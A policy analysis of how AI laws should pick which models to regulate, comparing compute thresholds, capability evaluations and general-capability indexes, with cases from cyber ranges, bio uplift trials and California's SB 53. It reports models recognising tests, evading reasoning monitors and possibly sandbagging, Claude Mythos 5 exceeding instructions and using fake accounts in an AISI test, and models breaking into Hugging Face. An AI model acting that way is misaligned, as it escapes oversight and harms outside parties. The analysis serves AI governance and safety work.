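Comparing models' compute with their developers' danger ratings is a more direct check. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, and "Critical" is the level above. Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it believes a model might substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or can't rule that out. The table covers models that have a compute estimate, a danger judgement or both. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except Llama's, which is calculated from Meta's published figures using the shortcut formula.

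| Model | Training compute | Quality of estimate | Developer's judgement of danger | At 10^25 | At 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | Below High | Correct | Correct |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | ASL-2 | False alarm | Correct |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Calculated | No significant help found in tests | False alarm | Correct |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | High for biology and chemistry | Correct | Miss |
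| GPT-4.5 | More than GPT-5 | Speculative | Medium | False alarm | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | No comparable rating | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | No comparable rating | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4 | No estimate | None | ASL-3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview | No estimate | None | Restricted release over exploit ability | Unknown | Unknown |
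| GLM-5.3 | No estimate | None | Parameters withheld for two weeks over cyber ability | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the first five models can be scored. A threshold of 10^25 produces three false alarms and no misses. A threshold of 10^26 produces no known false alarms but misses GPT-5, the only one of the five with a high rating. A miss is a more serious error than a false alarm for a law that uses compute as a filter.

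Five models are far too few to give an error rate, and the miss depends on a single estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. If GPT-5 used 1.6 times as much compute as estimated, it would be above 10^26 and would no longer be a miss. OpenAI also applied the High rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is a little more informative, because it depends only on which model used more compute. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less, OpenAI gave the higher danger rating to the model with the smaller training run.

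Missing disclosure limits this test more than anything else. Epoch AI lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or most other recent closed models, which are the ones most likely to have high ratings. Many of them probably exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and including them could greatly improve its record. Developers of open-weight models publish more about training but seldom assign comparable ratings, so the test leaves out the models that the threshold is most likely to miss.

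GLM-5.3's training compute is the most important unknown. Z.ai judged the model dangerous enough to delay releasing its parameters while it strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the company's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took 4.4 × 10^24 operations. If GLM-5.3 took less than about 2.3 times as much, the European threshold would not cover a model that its developer considered dangerous.

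### Biological design models

Some biological risks may come from biological design models, which train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary language and propose new sequences. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, and its developers reported 1.07 × 10^24 training operations. They used it to design a working fluorescent protein quite unlike any known natural one. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the shortcut formula. It can predict which mutations are likely to be harmful and write sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome.

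ESM3 and Evo 2 each used less than a quarter of the compute that would reach the European threshold, and any general threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many ordinary chatbots. This supports a separate threshold for biological models, such as the 10^23 operations set in the 2023 executive order. ESM3 used about ten times that amount and Evo 2 about twenty times.

Smaller models can also help design working viruses. Evo 1 had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, using roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of the executive order's threshold of 10^23. In 2025 researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, and the work needed experts and equipment. But the threshold would not have covered Evo 1 or AlphaFold.

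Training data may matter more than compute for biological models. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. Including these genomes would have added almost nothing to its training compute, but might have made it considerably more dangerous. Evo 2's parameters are public, so someone else could try to fine-tune it on the missing genomes with a small fraction of the original compute. A rule for biological models would therefore need to cover which sequences a model has trained on as well as how much compute it used.

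### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Thresholds also depend on how long a dangerous ability stays confined to the largest models. Few closed models have reliable compute figures, so researchers usually measure a slightly different period, the number of months before an open-weight model matches the best closed one.

Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. CAISI (2026) found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For cyber ability, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on twelve security benchmarks and looked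 for the first documented successes on real software.

| What the evaluators compared | Evaluator | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General ability, from January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Cyber tasks and simulated networks | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
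| Twelve security benchmarks | Lbath and colleagues | About 8 months |
| Finding and confirming flaws in real software | Lbath and colleagues | 10 to 14 months |

Lbath and colleagues treat their figures for real software as upper limits, because a model may have an ability for months before anyone documents its use. They also report an Anthropic comparison in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

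Any precise estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is doubtful for several reasons. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on public questions or tuned their models to them, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had rated the model above Claude Opus 4.7 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

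Other errors have the opposite effect. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed per task. The Decoder reports that a Lyptus Research study put the open-weight lag in cyber ability at 5.7 months. In the same study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long they take a human expert.

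Open-weight models can also be large. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It may well exceed the European threshold, but Epoch AI estimates that several earlier open-weight models were below it. One of these, Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on the general index in January 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4, which had used an estimated 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. So within six months of GPT-5's release, a model trained with little more than half the threshold amount of compute roughly matched its general ability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 High for biology. Kimi K2.5 may not have matched GPT-5's biological ability, but a regulator would have good reason to check. In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched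 frontier performance within a year.

### Small models and software flaws

Soon after the Mythos announcement, the security company AISLE tested eight small or cheap models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight spotted the flaw when given the relevant piece of code, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. On a subtler flaw in another system, only one of the eight recovered the full reasoning.

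These models had a much easier task than Mythos because they didn't have to search a large codebase, and the prompt told them what the code was for and asked them to look for weaknesses. A model that calls all code dangerous would also have passed. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b recognised every time that the flaw had been fixed, and three models reported a flaw every time.

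David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, made the task harder by supplying whole source files, up to about 4,500 lines long. They chose six flaws linked to Mythos and gave each model three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had spotted the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's isolated code but missed it all three times when it had to search the full files. The poor Claude result may not be Opus 4.7's, because the paper uses that name but gives the identifier of Claude Opus 4, which is nearly a year older. The models also had only 15 minutes for each stage of an attempt.

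Better tools can make up for some of this weakness. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple program for scanning whole codebases repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with a model as small as gpt-oss-20b. AISLE sells systems of this kind, so it has an interest in the result, but *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) also reports that suitable tools and context made weaker models much better at finding flaws, while making almost no difference to the strongest.

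Compute therefore seems to predict exploit development better than the ability to find flaws, where cheap models can partly match expensive ones if given good tools and many attempts. A threshold low enough to cover those cheap models would be hard to administer. OpenAI said gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer chip-hours to train than gpt-oss-120b, which suggests roughly 5 × 10^23 operations. That is a twentieth of the European threshold, and a threshold at that level would cover many ordinary models, including many that companies use to find and repair flaws in their own software.

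## Testing models for dangerous capabilities directly

A developer or regulator can also test directly what a model can do, using what researchers call a capability evaluation. The leading AI companies already use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, and California's law requires the largest companies to set their own capability thresholds. Evaluations are a more direct measure than compute of the capabilities the laws are meant to address. But they are harder to do well, and someone still has to decide which developers must run them.

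### From a harm scenario to a decision

An evaluation begins with a harm scenario, a specific account of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. The evaluators look for a step at which an attacker without the model would probably fail, and design a safe task that measures ability at that step. They then try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, for example by switching off its refusals, giving it tools and allowing long attempts. To interpret the score, they compare it with a baseline, such as what people achieve with only the internet or how long an expert takes. Finally, they use a threshold, ideally set in advance, to turn the score into a decision about safeguards or release.

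Anthropic followed roughly these steps before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, describes a trial of biological "uplift", or how much a model improves people's performance. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a scenario in which someone without specialist training wants to acquire a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Graders scored the plans.

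| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 |

Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's measured uplift was below 2.8, but its true uplift could have been above that. The averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of error of about 13 points, so true averages of 20 and 70 percent, for example, would mean an uplift of 3.5. Based on this trial and other biological tests, Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for its ASL-3 protections, and applied them.

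Someone with a good written plan is still far from having a weapon. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2 percent of those with access to language models and 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. That is about four people and five people, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference in completion. The models seemed to help a little on individual tasks, with a pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold increase in success and a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The two trials used different tasks and models, but together they suggest that uplift on written plans can overstate uplift in the laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025.

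### Simulated network attacks

Cyber evaluations can be more realistic, because models can attack an actual computer network built as a simulation, called a cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to imitate a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weakness that AISI had planted for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy tests whether a model can break into a network that has no deliberate weakness. AISI gave the models a goal but no guidance on how to achieve it.

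AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table also includes figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
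| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening if the true success rate were below about 78 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost around $50.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The results are therefore strong evidence of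 what the models can do once they have a foothold in a well-configured network, but weaker evidence of whether they could get into a company with an alert security team.

AISI also ran the models without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cyber evaluations, since the purpose is to learn what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals. Developers measure the safeguards separately. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks in one test set, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

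OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability, and AISI said its results supported that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a goal. Zero Energy fits most of this definition, though the set-up error weakens the "start to finish" part. Scores on other tests also jumped between the two generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

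### What each kind of threshold is for

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes and can't replace one another. Compute serves as the early filter. Capabilities are more closely tied to risk and still fairly practical to test, so a capability threshold should trigger additional safeguards or a pause. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as some other industries already do. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

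Ideally the decision would rest on risk, but nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the routes from a capability to harm, and finally works out how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded the limit. A simplified version for biological weapons might look like this:

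extra attacks = attempts × share using the model × success rate without it × (uplift − 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups attempt an attack in a decade, half of them use the model, and each would have a 1 percent chance of success without it. If the model multiplies that chance by a factor called uplift, it adds 0.1 × (uplift − 1) expected successful attacks. If society accepts at most 0.05 extra successful attacks a decade, the capability threshold should be an uplift of 1.5. If safeguards cut the share of groups that can use the model from half to 5 percent, the threshold can rise to 6. The threshold therefore depends on the safeguards and on the world outside the model. Because nobody knows the real numbers well, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not settle them.

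In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. The companies' thresholds still differ in what they measure. The table paraphrases OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the categories in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

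| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps a novice make a known threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Separate categories for known and novel weapons | Helps people with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems, or invents and executes new attacks | No separate category | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
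| Automated AI research | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: like a superhuman research scientist, or a several-fold speed-up in producing new models | Automates AI research, with an earlier warning threshold | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates a research team's work |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. It is principled but hard to test, since converting a benchmark score into expected harm requires a calculation like the one above. OpenAI's wording describes something closer to a task, so an evaluator can compare it with a result like Zero Energy. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its ability to build exploits, even though the company's risk report has no separate category for cyberattack. A regulator who relied only on the formal thresholds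 would find that the companies treat the same ability differently.

Companies can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the changes since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as tests improve. But Koessler and colleagues value thresholds partly because setting them in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting a risk later. A company that revises its thresholds as its models get close to them loses some of that protection.

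### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A model that breaks into a hardened network in twelve out of twelve attempts clearly has that ability. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, but developers often need to do so because their case for releasing a model may rest on what AISI researchers call an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for such arguments about cyberattacks. Inability arguments are weaker when testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, when the model detects that it is being tested, or when the tests have become too easy for current models.

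An evaluation can miss a capability if it includes too few attempts. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts will fail ten in a row about 35 percent of the time, and an evaluator who stopped there would record no ability. An attacker who made thirty attempts would have a 96 percent chance of at least one success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, thirty attempts would cost about $5,000.

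Evaluators may also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. According to Zorz, AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved the Zero Energy results. In the Lyptus Research study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens more than tripled the length of the tasks it could handle. Evaluators respond by removing refusals, giving each attempt a larger budget and leaving a safety margin, so that they treat a model as dangerous somewhat before the tests establish that it is. Anthropic applied such a margin to Opus 4, as did OpenAI in August 2026, when it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. A margin helps evaluators miss fewer dangerous models but causes more false alarms. I think that is usually the right trade for severe harms, though it leaves a developer with poor tests an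 odd choice between taking heavy precautions and making a bad argument for taking none.

Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use, or might deliberately do badly (sandbagging).

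A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens evidence of good behaviour most. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

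Capability tests are less affected by a model's awareness that it is being tested, because knowing that a network is simulated doesn't give a model the skill to break into it. Awareness can only hide an ability, so it casts doubt on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but not on the Astra models' successes. Evaluators can make hiding harder by training a copy of the model to do well on the task, or by making the test more realistic. But realism can make a test more dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker, and after the Mythos 5 incident it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that the institute introduced before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. Those controls may also make it easier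 for a model to recognise a test.

Tests also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to gentic.news. The model succeeded three times in ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded six times in ten and solved an industrial range that no model had passed before. AISI then spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range to last much longer.

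METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and likewise could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research have reached their ceiling too.

A test on which models score near the maximum can still show that a model has crossed a threshold. It can no longer support an argument that a model is incapable of serious harm, or separate a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. Evaluators can restore some of its value by replacing the questions. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 100 percent on the exploit test ExploitBench, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap may be partly because older flaws appeared in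 the training data. However, experts have to update the questions every few months, and any particular test named in a law would soon be obsolete.

### Late results

Evaluators can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and they can have little time before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched it within about a week, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1.

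Developers can test versions saved during training instead of waiting for the finished model, and OpenAI's August warning about Astra came from preliminary evaluations. Outsiders can also examine models that a company uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes such a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Early testing shortens the delay considerably, but before training begins there is no model to test, while planned compute is already available.

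### Developers who grade themselves

Companies choose most of their own tests, run them, and decide what the results mean, while rating a model dangerous can delay a profitable product. Outside reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of how well this works, partly because Anthropic has allowed more of them.

The first reviews were critical. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim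 was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the conclusion is only as reliable as the capability tests, and it is hard to prove that a model can't do something.

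In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Two competent groups could thus assess the same models and disagree about whether they had crossed a threshold, though Anthropic had far more reason than METR to prefer a particular answer.

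These reviewers worked under constraints. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, but readers can't check them.

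Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the arrangement by arguing that outsiders need deep access to information the company can't publish, some of which would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic gives METR's team access like an employee's, lets METR publish its results, and is bringing in other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio.

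METR's published disagreements are fair evidence that it is willing to criticise Anthropic, but it still lacks authority over the company. It can report that a threshold has probably been crossed but can't make Anthropic act. Public bodies are better placed. AISI's Zero Energy results came from a government institute with no product to sell, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American governments. For closed models, though, government testers need the developer's cooperation to examine a version without safeguards before release, unless a law gives them the right to do so.

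### Whether testing can do without a size filter

A law could require every developer to test every model, regardless of the compute used to train it. Even a small company might be able to afford the computing, since twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. Most of the expense is in building the test, keeping a capable agent from escaping it, and paying experts to elicit and interpret the results. A biological trial also needs dozens of participants and graders. Few small developers could arrange all this for every model they fine-tune.

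Governments could instead choose which models to test by reputation, as they presumably did with Kimi K3. This works for widely discussed models but would probably miss an obscure model distilled from a strong one. If a model is open-weight, people may have already downloaded it by the time it is tested.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have full access to their own models, yet their 2024 policies both used growth in effective compute to help decide when to repeat dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase or six months, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase or three months. The time limits were meant to catch improvements from post-training, so neither company relied on compute alone.

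Evaluations can therefore work without a compute threshold, but because they are expensive, they still need a cheaper filter to determine which developers must run them. Once a model exists, that filter can use something other than compute.

### General capability as a trigger

A law could require dangerous-capability tests for any model that scores above a set level on a general capability index based on ordinary benchmarks, such as the one from Epoch AI. The score would reflect ability from every source, including better algorithms, reasoning training and distillation, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide which operations to count toward training compute.

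Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all scored between 147 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, despite large differences in their estimated training compute. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP leaves out Kimi K2.5, and one of 10^26 leaves out GPT-5 as well. An index threshold of 145 would select all three for testing. It would not establish that any of them was dangerous, but this is acceptable because the threshold would only be used to choose which models to test.

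A general-capability index is also harder to cheat than a dangerous-capability test as a regulatory trigger. A developer loses no business when its model does badly on questions about pathogens, but deliberately scoring badly on coding, mathematics and general knowledge to avoid regulation would put customers off. A company that kept its best model for internal use wouldn't face that pressure, so a law would have to require it to run the benchmarks and report the results.

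The index has weaknesses that compute lacks. Nobody can calculate it before training, so a law would still need compute, or a forecast based on compute, for early duties such as protecting the model from theft. The index also has to add new benchmarks as models reach top scores on the old ones. Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind the index in November 2026, and a company could hardly plan around a legal threshold that moved with each such revision. A statute would have to specify a version of the index and name a body to maintain it.

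A model's general ability can also be a poor guide to a specific danger. GLM-5.2, for example, nearly matched Mythos Preview on science questions but was far behind it at building browser attacks. An index threshold low enough to include a model with unusual cyber skill would also include many ordinary models, which would mean more testing but no great harm. Biological design models such as Evo 2 are a bigger problem because they don't answer exam questions and so would have no score. They would need a separate trigger, based on the sequences they were trained on or on tests of what they can design.

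The EU could try an index without amending its law. The European Commission can already designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and consider benchmark results when it does, so it could announce that it will examine any general-purpose model that scores above a certain level on the index. California, New York and Illinois would each have to amend a statute first.

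## The July 2026 security incidents and the dispute over the line

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts a few days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's SB 53 had been in force since January but did not require OpenAI to report the incident, which the public learned about because OpenAI announced it.

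Companies and politicians have argued ever since about which models such a law should cover. Much of the argument is about the 10^26 threshold, although the threshold may not be why the law didn't apply.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law because the law relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that California officials said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, which could refer to the size of the models or to the seriousness of what they did. OpenAI's request for changes suggests a third reason, that the models were still in training or evaluation.

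The wording of the law suggests that seriousness was at least part of the problem. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a frontier model's parameters, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
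- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage could hardly count as a reportable incident except as deception, and a developer could dispute that. Every item on the list also depends on the compute threshold, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish is right that nothing OpenAI's models did could have been reportable if they were below the threshold, but OpenAI could probably have stayed silent even if they were above it. AI companies usually keep their training totals secret, and McCandlish says Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures, so his explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

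It probably mattered less that the models were unfinished. SB 53 already applies to companies that have only started training a frontier model, and large developers must report to the state on risks from internal use. But a model planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations passes 10^26 only halfway through training, and on a literal reading of the law, an incident before then doesn't involve a frontier model. A law could close this gap by counting planned compute. Europe's rules partly do this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission once it knows its model will cross the EU threshold.

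Lowering the threshold would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. With a threshold of 10^25, the law would probably have covered OpenAI's models, but not a break-in without casualties. Broadening the definition of an incident would not have extended the law to models below the threshold.

Some of these gaps came from late compromises. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators changed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. An earlier version therefore seems to have covered some models of the kind McCandlish is worried about.

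Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. That bill used the same 10^26 threshold and added a cost test, so on compute alone it would have been no better at covering these models. But its threshold would have been easier to change. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* required the state's Government Operations Agency to set new compute thresholds by regulation, and kept the original definition in force from January 2027 if the agency had not acted. Changing the threshold in SB 53 requires a new statute.

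### What OpenAI and California proposed

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen it. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The company would define a serious incident as model conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because the definition includes conduct that "could" do this, developers would have to report some attempts that did no damage.

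This would correct the definition that probably excluded the July break-in. As Constantin describes it, the request covers the stage of development and the model's conduct but does not address the 10^26 threshold. If "frontier model" kept its present meaning, a more efficient model trained below that threshold could do the same thing and still fall outside the law.

Newsom went further in September and ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office, then published its recommendations on 18 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

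A summary from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and develop verified ways of shutting down their models.

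None of the listed proposals gives a new compute threshold. If standards applied to all AI companies, the threshold would no longer determine who has duties. That would be the simplest way to avoid missing dangerous models below the threshold, but the standards would also cover a great many harmless models. If "all" includes a three-person company fine-tuning a model to sort invoices, independent testing at every stage would be far too expensive, and regulators would need some way to decide who must do it. They could set cheap minimum standards for every company and keep a filter for the expensive tests.

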